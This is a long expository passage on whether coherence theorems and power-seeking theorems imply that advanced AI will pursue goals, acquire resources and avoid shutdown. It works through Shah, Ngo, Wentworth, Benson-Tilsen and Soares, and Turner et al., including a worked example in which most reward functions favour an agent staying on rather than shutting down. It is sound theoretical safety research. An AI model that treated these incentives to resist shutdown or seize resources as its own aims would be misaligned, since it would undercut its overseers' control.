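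Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is still true, but it barely constrains an agent that knows exactly what each action will lead to. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with given probabilities. Without uncertainty, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking, and any agent can meet that requirement by ranking the history it chose above all the others. Shah later used this to argue that danger from AI can't follow from the theorem. He reasoned that a sound argument for the danger should also work in a universe where the AI can predict everything perfectly. But in that universe the theorem amounts to transitivity, and nobody would infer from transitivity alone that a machine will take over the world.

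Shah argues that a twitching robot can't be dismissed as too stupid to be relevant, because it could contain a very accurate model of the world that has no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but an argument that relies on what people would build is no longer an argument from coherence. He makes a similar concession about systems that store a utility function explicitly and calculate how to maximize it. He expects most of them to pursue goals, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple, whereas the twitching robot's function can be as complicated as its behavior.

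Shah also discusses Omohundro, whose paper on AI drives assumes a system with goals and derives both expected-utility maximization and the drives from that. Coherence arguments can't replace the assumption that the system has goals. The twitcher satisfies C4, the conclusion that capable agents act as expected-utility maximizers, but not I1, the premise that capable agents maximize expected utility over outcomes. Its utility depends on its actions rather than on their results. Without a further premise, the inference from C4 to I1 is therefore invalid, and the combined argument fails at that step, before it can become circular.

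### What counts as the same outcome

One possible response is to allow only utility functions over states of the world, a restriction Richard Ngo examines in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern an agent's hypothetical preferences at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's argument is about what agents visibly do over time. Connecting the two requires deciding what counts as an outcome.

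Ngo describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, such as being in San Francisco, these payments reveal a cycle in its preferences. If outcomes are whole trajectories of the world, the agent may simply enjoy the circuit, like the happy fruit trader. Yudkowsky treats such a trip as incoherent, so he must have something closer to states in mind. But Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires a utility function to be defined over states, and he knows of no compelling argument that highly optimized agents will have such a function.

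The restriction would also exclude some reasonable goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have been lost or faked. Shah suggested to him a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

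Even if an agent cares only about states, its choices need not count as circular, because it never returns to exactly the same state. Ngo's traveler comes home a little older, perhaps sunburned, and with new memories. People usually ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, although accepting leaves them with both an ice cream and a memory of having refused one. No coherence theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about that memory.

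Ngo concludes that the claim about coherent agents has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that people consider important, and that the standard theorems do not provide a way to do this. He later wrote that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he still stood by the post's overall argument. The hospital example avoids the problem because Yudkowsky sorts the outcomes himself by stipulating that only lives count, even though Robert's memories also differ depending on what he buys.

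### The assumption about resources

In *Alignment Newsletter #167* (2021), Shah wrote that coherence arguments need to be combined with some other assumption, such as a resource "over which the agent has no terminal preferences." A terminal preference is a preference for something as an end in itself. Robert has none about dollars, so if he could have saved more lives with the same dollars, he has made a mistake. The twitcher does have a terminal preference about batteries, since its utility falls whenever it picks one up, so an observer who calls the unused batteries a waste is ignoring what the twitcher wants.

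A resource of this kind must also be useful to the agent. Another robot might get 1 for every twitch, whether or not it is carrying batteries, and never run out of power. It would have no terminal preference about batteries, but it would also have no reason to collect or keep them. Robert guards his budget because he is indifferent to dollars in themselves but can turn them into lives. Terminal indifference isn't strictly necessary for C1, since a miser who loves money for its own sake also prefers more of it to less. But that love of money is peculiar to misers, so an argument meant to cover agents with unknown goals needs a resource that they would want as a means to something else.

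Shah noted in a comment on his post that people reach stronger conclusions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem alone implies by adding conditions, such as that utility must rise with an agent's money. A year after the post, he wrote that readers were getting the impression from Yudkowsky's essay that the theorems imply goal-directed agents, whether or not Yudkowsky had meant that.

This criticism is only partly fair to the essay. Yudkowsky states his supposition about Robert's indifference to money, says that Alice's loss depends on apples having some value to her, and admits in a footnote that the pizza example assumes a preference for more money. He also warns that his examples are informal arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and refers readers to harder results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. But when he turns to machines at the end, he asks what an advanced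 intelligence would look like if people could not see it "visibly running around in circles." He does not specify what the machine wants, as he did for Robert and Alice, and without that information nobody can tell whether running in circles would be wasteful or enjoyable for it.

A reader of the newsletter disagreed with Shah that anything was missing, writing that coherence arguments are sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent over. Shah answered that this is itself an assumption, and not obviously true. The reader replied that every coherence argument already specifies the kind of outcome it is about, so Shah was assuming nothing beyond what the original argument did. The reader accepted that the original argument could still fail.

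Shah thought they were mostly disagreeing about the word "assumption." He wrote the reasoning out as a chain:

? ⟹ the agent is rational over states of the world ⟹ the agent pursues convergent instrumental subgoals

"Rational" here means satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the subgoals are things like acquiring resources. Someone who starts from the middle claim doesn't need to fill in the question mark. Shah wanted to know whether people might build an AI that causes a catastrophe, so he needed a reason to think that a real system would satisfy the middle claim.

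Both ways of describing the argument are legitimate, but Shah's is more useful for detecting circularity. If the type of outcome is part of the setup, then the claim that agents care about states is an assumption made before any theorem applies, and avoiding waste can't support it. An agent that is indifferent between all states satisfies the axioms but has no use for resources, so the step from the middle of the chain to the end can hold only for most utility functions over states, or for some chosen class of them.

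Few of Shah's critics disputed his logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but incomplete because it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts also accepts that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, and Grace's reply is about what coherence makes likely. Coherence alone does not make an agent want resources, so anyone who predicts that an agent will want them must say what its goals are and how resources would help. When the goals are unknown, the natural way to do this is to claim that resources help with most goals. The researcher John Wentworth had already told Shah that limited resources are everywhere.

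## Wentworth's appeal to instrumental convergence to justify the resource, 2020 to 2024

Wentworth made that remark in 2020, in a discussion under his review of Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In the review, he praises the essay but acknowledges that coherence theorems assume an agent that wants more of some resource. To justify this assumption, he cited instrumental convergence. He thus argued from I3, that most capable agents seek resources, to C1, that the agent prefers more of some tradeable good to less. If C1 then supports C4, and C4 is the only reason to accept I1, the reasoning is circular.

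### Money as a measuring stick

Wentworth thinks many critics of coherence arguments have the wrong theorem in mind, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which takes probabilities as given. Savage's theorem and Wald's complete class theorem instead derive an agent's probabilities from its choices. He says theorems of this kind show, roughly, that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer or uses more resources than it needed to for what it got. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that any theorem shows this.

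Regardless of who is right about the theorems, we can say that a system throws resources away only after specifying what the resources are. Wentworth explicitly assumes that the system wants more of the resource, then infers its other preferences from what it spends. If it gives up money to get from Y to X, he infers that it prefers X to Y.

In 2022 he returned to the subject and called money a measuring stick of utility, because more of it is better, other things equal, and amounts of it add up across decisions. A dollar spent on one upgrade and a dollar spent on another make two dollars. Similarly, longer distances get bigger numbers on a ruler, and lengths laid end to end add up.

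Wentworth also uses the measuring stick to answer the objection that every system maximizes some utility function. Someone who pays $3 to trade through a cycle of pizza toppings, ending with the one they started with, either has no utility function over toppings or does not always prefer more money with the same topping, though they may well maximize a utility function over their history of upgrades. A coherence theorem therefore has content only relative to a choice of resource and of things to have preferences about. Shah had made nearly the same point, but he counted the choice of resource as an extra assumption, while Wentworth treats it as part of the theorems.

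One commenter doubted that adding up was the right property to require. The commenter thought the important properties were that money buys other things and that having more of it is never worse. Deriving a utility function from prices shows what each property contributes.

### From prices to a utility function

Let p(Y → X) be the most that an agent would pay to swap topping Y for topping X. A negative price means that somebody has to pay the agent before it will swap. Suppose that two conditions hold:

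1. The price of going back is minus the price of going: p(X → Y) = −p(Y → X).
2. No cycle of trades at these prices loses the agent money.

Let S be the sum of the prices around any cycle. If S is positive, the agent loses S by going round once. If S is negative, the agent loses −S by going round the other way, because condition 1 gives every price the opposite sign in that direction. Condition 2 rules out both, so S = 0.

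Now take anchovy as a baseline and define u(X) = p(anchovy → X), with u(anchovy) = 0. The cycle from anchovy to Y to X and back to anchovy must sum to zero:

p(anchovy → Y) + p(Y → X) + p(X → anchovy) = 0

u(Y) + p(Y → X) − u(X) = 0

p(Y → X) = u(X) − u(Y)

Every price is a difference between two values of the same function. With three toppings, the prices might look like this:

| Swap | Price | New utility minus old |
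|---|---|---|
| anchovy → pepperoni | $2 | 2 − 0 |
| pepperoni → mushroom | $1 | 3 − 2 |
| mushroom → anchovy | −$3 | 0 − 3 |

If the agent accepted $2.40 to go back to anchovy, each trip round the circle would cost it 60 cents. If it demanded $3.60, it would also pay $3.60 to go directly from anchovy to mushroom, by condition 1. It would then receive $1 for moving to pepperoni and $2 for moving to anchovy, and would again lose 60 cents.

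This result avoids the triviality of Shah's construction because it allows predictions that could be wrong. Ten toppings form 45 pairs, and the nine prices that involve anchovy determine the other 36, so an observer who has learned those nine can predict the rest. By contrast, knowing that the twitching robot maximizes utility does not help an observer who has watched it for nine turns predict the tenth.

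The method can also measure how far an agent is from having a utility function. A comment on *Inferring Utility Functions* points out that any such set of arrows splits, in exactly one way, into a circular part and a part that comes from a utility function. For the agent that accepts $2.40, the circular part is 20 cents on each swap. The remaining $1.80, $0.80 and −$2.60 fit utilities of 0 for anchovy, 1.80 for pepperoni and 2.60 for mushroom.

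Besides wanting money, the agent has to meet several conditions:

- It has a price for every pair of toppings, with no gap between what it would pay to make a swap and what it would accept to undo it.
- Its prices do not depend on how much money it has.
- Its prices do not depend on how it came to hold its current topping. On a podcast about AI safety research, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that coherence theorems assume this without saying so, and that a financial market can break it without being open to a money pump.
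- Its prices stay the same over time. A bookmaker who gets private news changes the odds for no reason that customers can see, and loses nothing by it.
- It doesn't care about the trading itself, as the happy fruit trader does.

The condition about money on hand is stronger than it looks. Suppose an agent will always pay a fifth of its money to move from anchovy to pepperoni, and half its money to move from pepperoni to mushroom. Starting with $10, it pays $2 and then $4, ending with mushroom and $4. To go back, it asks for $4 and then $2, ending with anchovy and $10. It loses nothing on the round trip, and it always wants more money. But if it had started with $100, it would have paid $40 instead of $4 to move from pepperoni to mushroom, so its prices can't be a function of toppings alone.

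This agent is coherent. It has a utility function over toppings and money together, but dollars do not measure its preferences among toppings, because each extra dollar matters less to it the more it has. People are often like this. *Willingness to Pay* (Bar-Gill, 2020) formalizes the objection that differences in wealth make what people would pay a poor guide to what they prefer. So the commenter was right that an agent can avoid waste without valuing every dollar equally, but an observer who wants to infer utilities directly from prices needs something closer to what Wentworth asked for.

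The derivation so far involves no uncertainty, so it yields utility but not expected utility. To get expected utility, the agent must also put prices on gambles. Suppose mushroom is worth $3 more to it than anchovy, and it would pay 90 cents for a ticket that upgrades its pizza from anchovy to mushroom if it rains. It is then acting as though rain were 30 percent likely. It should also pay $2.10 for a ticket that upgrades the pizza if it does not rain, because the two tickets together guarantee the upgrade. Wentworth gives a similar example from finance, in which the prices of options on a stock imply a probability for each future price of the stock.

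The derivation starts from one agent that wants money and has orderly prices. It does not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, or that most agents want money. The argument can become circular only through the reason for believing that the agent wants money.

### Why expect the agent to want it?

In the 2020 review, Wentworth argued that instrumental convergence makes it likely that a suitable resource exists, at least for agents that have a significant impact on the world. He added that this argument is not part of the coherence theorems and takes some highly nontrivial steps. In 2022 he argued that money and energy help with a very wide variety of goals, so a very wide variety of optimizers should want them, and a system that throws them away will probably not be very good at steering the world. He called this "an intuitive, qualitative argument, not really a mathematical one."

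The charge that Wentworth argues in a circle is a reconstruction, based on comparing his defense of C1 with the usual case for instrumental convergence. Neither Shah nor the commenters on the 2022 post made it. Whether the charge is right depends on why Wentworth appeals to convergence, and his wording is consistent with at least three purposes.

Wentworth might be trying to prove that capable agents want resources. If the proof relies on I1 and I2, it assumes outcome-directed maximization in full, and using it to support C1 makes the combined argument circular.

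Bostrom's weaker premise, that capable agents are good at pursuing their final goals, avoids the circularity. It fits a definition in Yudkowsky's *Instrumental Convergence*, which calls an agent's strategy instrumental if the agent selects it because it expects the strategy to bring about some later state. This definition assumes that the agent cares about later states, but not that it maximizes expected utility, so it leaves Shah's original question open.

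With either version of the proof, someone who uses convergence to support C1 for a particular system also has to argue that the system resembles most agents. Whether it does depends on how people build and train it.

In much of his 2022 writing, Wentworth seems to be deciding which systems to discuss more than proving something about them. He says that we care about systems that steer some part of the world into a small set of states, and not really about those that maximize utility only in a trivial sense, as a rock does by being a rock.

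Suppose a robot can turn one coin to heads for each battery it has. Ten coins can land in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. With ten batteries, the robot can guarantee one arrangement, all heads. If it wastes three batteries, three coins are left to chance and 2³ = 8 arrangements remain possible. Wentworth measures steering in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities, so wasting the batteries cuts the robot's steering from ten bits to seven. An observer can work this out without knowing whether the robot has a utility function.

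If Wentworth is only restricting the subject in this way, he doesn't have to show that capable systems want resources, because he has set aside the systems that don't use them well. But a system can steer without wanting anything. A valley carries rain from anywhere in its basin to one lake, which greatly narrows where the water can end up, yet the valley has no use for batteries or money. The restriction needs to exclude valleys as well as rocks, and the obvious way to do that is to require that the system choose its actions for the sake of their results.

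Wentworth's other work makes the restriction to strong steerers even stronger. In *Distributed Decisions* (Wentworth, 2022), he describes arranging to watch his favorite film one evening. Because he steers the evening into the few states in which the film is playing, he infers from an earlier argument of his that he acts approximately like someone maximizing expected utility over that evening. If that inference is sound, limiting the discussion to strong steerers already limits it to approximate maximizers over outcomes, and the coherence theorems have little left to prove about them. The restriction is legitimate, but it means that the theorems can't be the reason for thinking that an advanced AI is a strong steerer.

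### Bacteria and abstract arguments

A more modest appeal would rest on observation. Money and energy are useful to the organisms, people and firms we know, so when we study one of these agents we can usually tell what it shouldn't waste. This appeal does not presuppose that anything maximizes expected utility. It was also the reading on which Wentworth and Shah came closest to agreeing.

Shah had granted that coherence theorems have content given the assumption about resources, but he thought this had little to do with the narrow setting of his post. Wentworth asked how narrow that setting was, since even the bacterium *E. coli* has to use limited resources efficiently. He expected the theorems to yield nontrivial predictions about a bacterium swimming in search of food. He accepted that these predictions might be false, because that would teach us something about bacteria and might lead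 to better theorems.

On AXRP, Wentworth explains how the bacterium finds sugar. Its small size makes its measurements of sugar very noisy, so it tracks the concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration is rising. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they meet sugar and lose them at a steady rate. These molecules also adapt to a constant level of sugar, so the number of phosphate groups indicates whether the level is rising.

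Biologists describe this as gathering information and pursuing a goal, but they model it as a system of chemical reactions that includes no goal. A coherence theorem could connect the two descriptions. If a bacterium regularly used five units of energy to reach an amount of sugar it could have reached with two, it would be wasting energy, as Robert wasted money on the liver. To check this, a biologist has to know that energy is scarce for bacteria and that sugar is useful to them. These are facts about bacteria, not about optimizers in general.

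Shah agreed. He wrote that for a particular system, the necessary assumptions are often easy and obvious, including what counts as a limited resource, and the theorems then have content. "It's the abstract argument that feels flawed to me," he wrote, meaning an argument made without knowing anything about an AI system except that it is intelligent. He had often heard people use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in this way. He also said that a talk that included the assumption about resources without pointing it out had misled many people, himself included, into thinking that simple axioms imply danger from AI. Wentworth accepted this as a fair answer and said that they basically agreed. He still thought that Shah had left many readers believing that coherence arguments are harder to apply to real systems than they are.

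A biologist who can observe a bacterium does not need to cite instrumental convergence to show that it needs energy. Convergence would be most useful for a system that nobody can examine yet, such as a future AI with unknown goals. For that system, past observations of bacteria and firms are evidence only by analogy, which limits the argument that combines them with convergence.

In a 2024 discussion under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024), Wentworth gave a different reason to expect future AI systems to use resources well. He argued that people will design and train them to be efficient with the resources people care about, and that a system's resource use is easy to measure. This argument is not circular, because it starts from what developers want and assumes nothing about the AI's own utility function. But it supports a weaker conclusion. The person he was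 answering objected that a system can have sensible preferences about a resource without maximizing it. For instance, a program trained to save electricity may not try to get more electricity than its task requires.

### Finding resources in the structure of the world

Wentworth wanted to identify resources by a method that didn't build in any notion of an agent, rather than by eye. Such a method might be a program that finds the resources in a simulation of a world with strange physics. We could then use a coherence theorem to tell which physical systems in the simulation are agents. Without such a method, we have to know what a system wants before we can say what it wastes. Wentworth had already suggested in his 2020 review that a better coherence theorem should derive resources rather than assume them.

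Wentworth starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference far away. A star's pull on other stars depends on its mass and position, and hardly at all on how the plasma inside it is moving. Wentworth sees the same pattern in strategy games such as *StarCraft*. Where a player's units are now has little effect on what the player can do much later, because there will be time to move them. The player's long-run options depend mainly on how many resources the player has to spend.

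*Distributed Decisions* applies the idea to a company. A cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know what happens at station 13 of an assembly line in Shenzhen. But if that station spends an extra ten cents on each item, the cashier has to charge about ten cents more. If the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the stores have that many fewer to sell. Thousands of local decisions affect one another only through a few totals, such as dollars and items, and Wentworth proposes that those totals are the company's resources.

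The reasoning can be written in a line. Let department i make choice aᵢ, which uses an amount rᵢ(aᵢ) of money, and suppose that the rest of the company feels the department's choice only through the total

R = r₁(a₁) + r₂(a₂) + … + rₙ(aₙ)

If the marketing department can run the same advertisements for less, then R falls, nothing else changes, and another department can use the money saved. Marketing should therefore behave as though it had a utility function over advertisements. This is the same argument as the one about Robert's budget, except that the company's structure now explains why money is the resource to count and why amounts of it have to add, which was one of the two properties of a measuring stick.

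If this had worked completely, it would have removed the threat of circularity. Convergence would no longer have to support C1, because both would follow from how the world is structured, along with the assumption that the agent has a distant goal. The 2020 review remarks that loosely connected decisions, linked by a few summary quantities, are exactly the setting that produces instrumental convergence. An agent can influence a distant goal only through those quantities, so agents with different distant goals will compete to control the same ones. Alex Turner, whose own work defines power as the ability to achieve goals in general, liked the idea.

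But the proposal only partly avoids assuming agents. A computer could in principle find the quantities that carry influence over long distances by examining the physics alone, but it would find too many. *Distributed Decisions* mentions that the walls of a store reveal facts about concrete that also hold in the factory, and sets such facts aside because no action controls them. Applying that test requires already knowing what counts as an action and whose it is. A comment on the 2022 post raised the same difficulty. An enemy's resources make an agent worse off, so the agent wants resources under its own control, and defining a resource then requires defining the agent.

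Physics also doesn't determine whether more or less of a quantity is better. A factory's emissions, like its revenue, add up across departments and affect people far away, but the owners want fewer emissions and more revenue. The sum R would be equally easy to find in both cases, but we have to bring in a goal to establish that the agent prefers a larger R.

Wentworth acknowledged most of this. A reader was puzzled that a well-preserved piece of information could be a resource, since resources get used up. Wentworth replied that he shared most of the reader's confusions. He said that resources had to be more than well-preserved summaries, and that there should be some further condition about control or ownership and about additivity. He also said that none of his posts had yet distinguished actions from observations.

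The formal side of the work does not close the gap either. *Request for Distillation Coherence of Distributed Decisions* considers a system that makes many decisions, each with access to different information. When one part of the system sees input x, its choice affects only the possible worlds in which it would see x. The part of the total that depends on this choice is

P(x) · E[u | x]

and since P(x) is a fixed positive number, the best choice is the one that maximizes expected utility given x. This explains how the cashier and the assembly line can serve one goal without sharing what they know. But it begins with a system that maximizes expected utility as a whole, so it can't be a reason to believe that systems do.

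### A coherence theorem without a resource

By 2024 Wentworth described the emphasis on resources as his old view. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem that mentions no money, trades or adversaries. An agent moves through a series of states, knows exactly where each action leads, and cares only about the state it is in at a final time T. The value of being in state S at an earlier time t is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach, which one can compute by working backwards:

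V(S, t) = the largest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can move to next

An example from the comments shows how the theorem works. A building has a front door and a side door, and from either door the agent can go to room A or room B, where it stops. Suppose its policy is to choose A when it enters by the front and B when it enters by the side. The first choice is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and the second only if B is worth at least as much as A. Both can be optimal only if the rooms have equal value, so the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care which room it ends up in.

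The theorem generalizes this. If a policy's inconsistent choices link all the final states together, the policy can be optimal only if those states all have the same value. The converse also holds. For example, suppose an agent can move to any state at any time but always stays where it is. Whichever state it starts in, it passes up all the others, so its policy is optimal only if all the states are equally good.

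Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) works through a game with the same structure. The player starts with a whole number between 0 and 99, has ten turns to change it, and scores points only for the final number. From 23, the player can move to 25, 22 or 70, or stay at 23. Whatever the final numbers are worth, the value of holding 23 at one turn must equal the highest of the values of 23, 25, 22 and 70 at the next. An observer can check a player's stored values against rules like this without knowing the player's goal, because the rules come from the game.

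In the pizza example, money gave the agent something to lose, and it let an observer who knew nothing about the agent's tastes see that the agent was three dollars short. In the theorem, unequal values for the final states give the agent something to lose. The observer compares choices between the same two options, which is possible because different paths lead to the same state.

Under the theorem, money matters only as part of the final state, like anything else. By this standard, an agent that trades fruit in a circle for free makes no mistake if it ends with the fruit it wants. If the final state includes the agent's bank balance, and the agent prefers a larger one, then paying for the swaps makes its policy worse than not trading. This preference for money is C1 again, and the theorem doesn't assume it, so it has to come from the agent's goal.

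Wentworth and Lorell state that the theorem also depends on the agent having no preferences about what happens before the end. Shah pointed out that if the agent can receive rewards along the way, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards. The same problem arises if the final state contains a record of the past. One commenter supposed that entering room A from the front and entering it from the side are different final states. The agent can then consistently prefer to go straight ahead, choosing A from the front and B from the side.

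The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued more generally that if only one path leads from the start to each final state, then every path is the best way to reach its end, and the theorem rules out no behavior. He granted that the laws of physics may technically make the real world like this, in which case a wish never to use one's little finger could count as an extremely complicated wish about air molecules in 2050. But he thought this was irrelevant in practice, because as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same result. For example, someone who cares only about what is written in a ledger in 2050 can do as they please for 25 years and then alter the ledger.

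Another commenter, who later doubted that having sensible preferences about a resource makes an agent a maximizer, came closest to making the charge of circularity. The commenter thought that assigning values to outcomes and supposing that the agent tries to maximize them was "begging most of the question." Coherence theorems usually start with preferences and prove that a utility function fits them, whereas Wentworth and Lorell start with the utilities. Wentworth replied that the theorem was meant to complement his earlier argument that steering part of the world amounts to maximizing a utility function over it.

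The objection is right that the theorem gives no reason to think a capable system cares about final states. But the theorem still has content, because it provides a test that a policy can fail, and it extends to policies that are only nearly optimal. It does not extend easily to agents that are unsure what state they are in, and because it involves no probabilities, it doesn't show how an agent should weigh risks.

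Wentworth later claimed that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must act roughly like a maximizer of some utility function over distant things. Byrnes preferred to leave out the utility function, say that systems with preferences about the distant future are dangerous, and then discuss whether people are likely to build them. Both versions make the assumption about outcomes explicit, and neither needs instrumental convergence to support it.

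A form of convergence does follow from the same setup, for the same reason that spare resources can't hurt an agent that is free to leave them unused. If the agent can reach from state A every final state that it could reach from state B, and some others besides, then

V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t)

for any values that the agent might place on the final states. The inequality is strict whenever one of the extra states is better than everything reachable from B. In this small world, consistency and the usefulness of open options both follow from the assumption that the agent cares about how things end, and neither is a premise for the other. How many goals make the inequality strict is a matter of counting.

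## Power-seeking theorems and what they assume, 2016 to 2026

Extra options can't hurt an agent that cares only about how things end, but they don't help if they include nothing it wants. Instrumental convergence requires that, for most goals, extra options include something the agent wants. Since 2016, several researchers have proved versions of this claim, and philosophers now call these results power-seeking theorems. The theorems differ in how well the agent has to choose, what its goals can be about, and what "most" means.

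### Resources in a universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, wanted to put Omohundro's argument on a mathematical footing. Their model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region. It also has a pool of resources to share out among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. Every action has a known result, so the agent never has to weigh probabilities. Its utility is a sum over the final states of the regions,

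U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

and it follows a strategy that makes this sum as large as possible.

Suppose the agent does not care what happens in region i, so that Uᵢ is constant. Suppose also that it can collect resources there by a method that yields more than it uses, as solar panels do if they return more energy than it took to build them. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from region i, because a strategy that leaves the region alone gets the same utility there and less from the other regions.

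In a toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region that reads 000 but not about a second region of three bits. Using only the first region, it can burn one bit to flip another, leaving a single 1. If it burns the three bits in the second region, it can turn the first into 111.

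The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the second region. Burning those bits raises the first region's total from 1 to 3, so the agent will take something from the second region whenever that region's state matters to it by less than 2. If keeping the second region unchanged is worth 1.5, leaving it alone yields 2.5 and burning it yields 3. If keeping it unchanged is worth 2.5, the agent leaves it alone, because that yields 3.5.

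Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources in this way, but they do not count goals or assign probabilities to them. The theorem covers every utility function that meets its conditions but does not establish how many do. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the result concerns how an agent makes tradeoffs and adds little to familiar discussions of them. The example partly supports his objection, since whether the second region survives depends on whether the agent values it at 1.5 or 2.5, and we can't infer from the theorem which value to expect.

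The model also assumes an agent that always finds the best strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is close to assuming omniscience. They expect a powerful system that only approximates maximization to strip the region of resources too, if it can work out how.

### Swapping rewards between end states

Saying how many goals favor keeping options open requires a way to count them. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues supplied one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) and presented the finished version at a machine learning conference in 2021.

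The theorems use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the agent is always in one of finitely many states and can see which one. Its action determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, one that collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

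In a simple example, an agent can either shut down or stay on. If it shuts down, it is in the state Off forever. If it stays on, it reaches a hallway, from which it can enter room X or room Y and remain there. The agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only its end state matters. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three end states in six ways.

| Off | X | Y | Best first action |
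|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | stay on |

Four of the six assignments favor staying on, just as a second dollar in the fruit example helped an agent under four of the six possible rankings.

The proof of the general theorem swaps rewards. In the first row, Off is best. Swapping the rewards of Off and X gives the third row, in which staying on is best. The same swap turns the second row into the fifth. The swap never turns two different reward assignments into the same one, so at least as many assignments favor staying on as favor shutting down. Swapping the rewards of Off and Y produces the other two rows.

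This works because the options that come with staying on contain a copy of the option that comes with shutting down. That is, one can relabel the states so that everything the agent could do after shutting down becomes something it could do after staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that whenever one action's options contain such a copy of another's, and the agent can't reach either set of options in some other way, the first action is optimal for most reward functions. To define "most", they take any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and form all its permuted versions by reassigning the rewards to different states. At least as many of these versions favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one.

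That guarantee is weaker than the four-to-two count in the table. Turner and colleagues asked whether a larger set of options guarantees a more lopsided count, and a later paper proved that it does. If staying on gives access to N end states and all the rewards differ, N out of every N + 1 assignments favor staying on. With 99 rooms instead of two, the share is 99 percent.

They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

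POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the power of Off is 1/2, the average of one such number, and the power of the hallway is 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

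Moving to the state with more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. From the first state, the agent can reach every end state it can reach from the second, and one more. But when rewards are random, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions. The claim that optimal agents tend to seek power is therefore not true by definition.

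The theorem is about options, and the paper only conjectures that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its options and can use them. An appendix points out that some policy has the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say the reader has the power to win. It then describes a choice between two doors. Behind the left door, half of the available actions lead to one end state and half to another. Behind the right door are three end states, but two of them each require one specific action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An agent that learns by trial and error can in practice reach more end states through the left door, although the right door has more by the formal count.

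### From utility functions to coherent preferences

In a 2021 post, Turner connected this way of counting to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, they determine its utility function except for its zero point and unit. If we relabel the outcomes in those preferences, the new preferences also satisfy the axioms, and the relabeled utility function represents them. Counting permuted utility functions therefore also counts permuted preferences. In the small example, four of the six ways to rank Off, X and Y without ties favor staying on.

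Turner inferred that, where the theorems apply, learning that an agent is coherent should make us more confident that it will prefer to stay on and keep its options open. This agrees with Katja Grace's view that coherence can make some behaviors more probable without ruling any out.

Counting incoherent preferences too shows how such evidence could arise. There are three pairs among Off, X and Y, so an agent can prefer one member of each pair in 2³ = 8 ways. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles. In one cycle, the agent prefers Off to X, X to Y, and Y to Off. If it can foresee its own choices, it knows that it would enter X from the hallway, and it shuts down because it prefers Off to X. In the opposite cycle, it would enter Y but prefers Off to Y, so it also shuts down. If all eight patterns are equally likely, the probability that the agent stays on is 4/8. Learning that its preferences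 contain no cycle raises this to 4/6.

The same count shows why the result can't easily support C1, the premise that the agent prefers more of some tradeable good to less. A money pump argument has to show agents with cyclic preferences that they are losing something, but in this example both such agents give up their options willingly. An agent that didn't foresee its choice in the hallway might act differently, and three end states are too few to support any general claim about incoherent agents. But the theorem counts only agents that have a ranking, so it gives no reason to think that the others value options or resources.

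### When the count comes out even

Turner also showed that the asymmetry depends on what the utility function is defined over. Suppose the agent presses a button twice, choosing left or right each time. Pressing left first shuts it down, and the second press has no effect. Pressing right first takes it to the hallway, where each button leads to one of the two rooms.

| Buttons pressed | Result |
|---|---|
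| left, left | Off |
| left, right | Off |
| right, left | X |
| right, right | Y |

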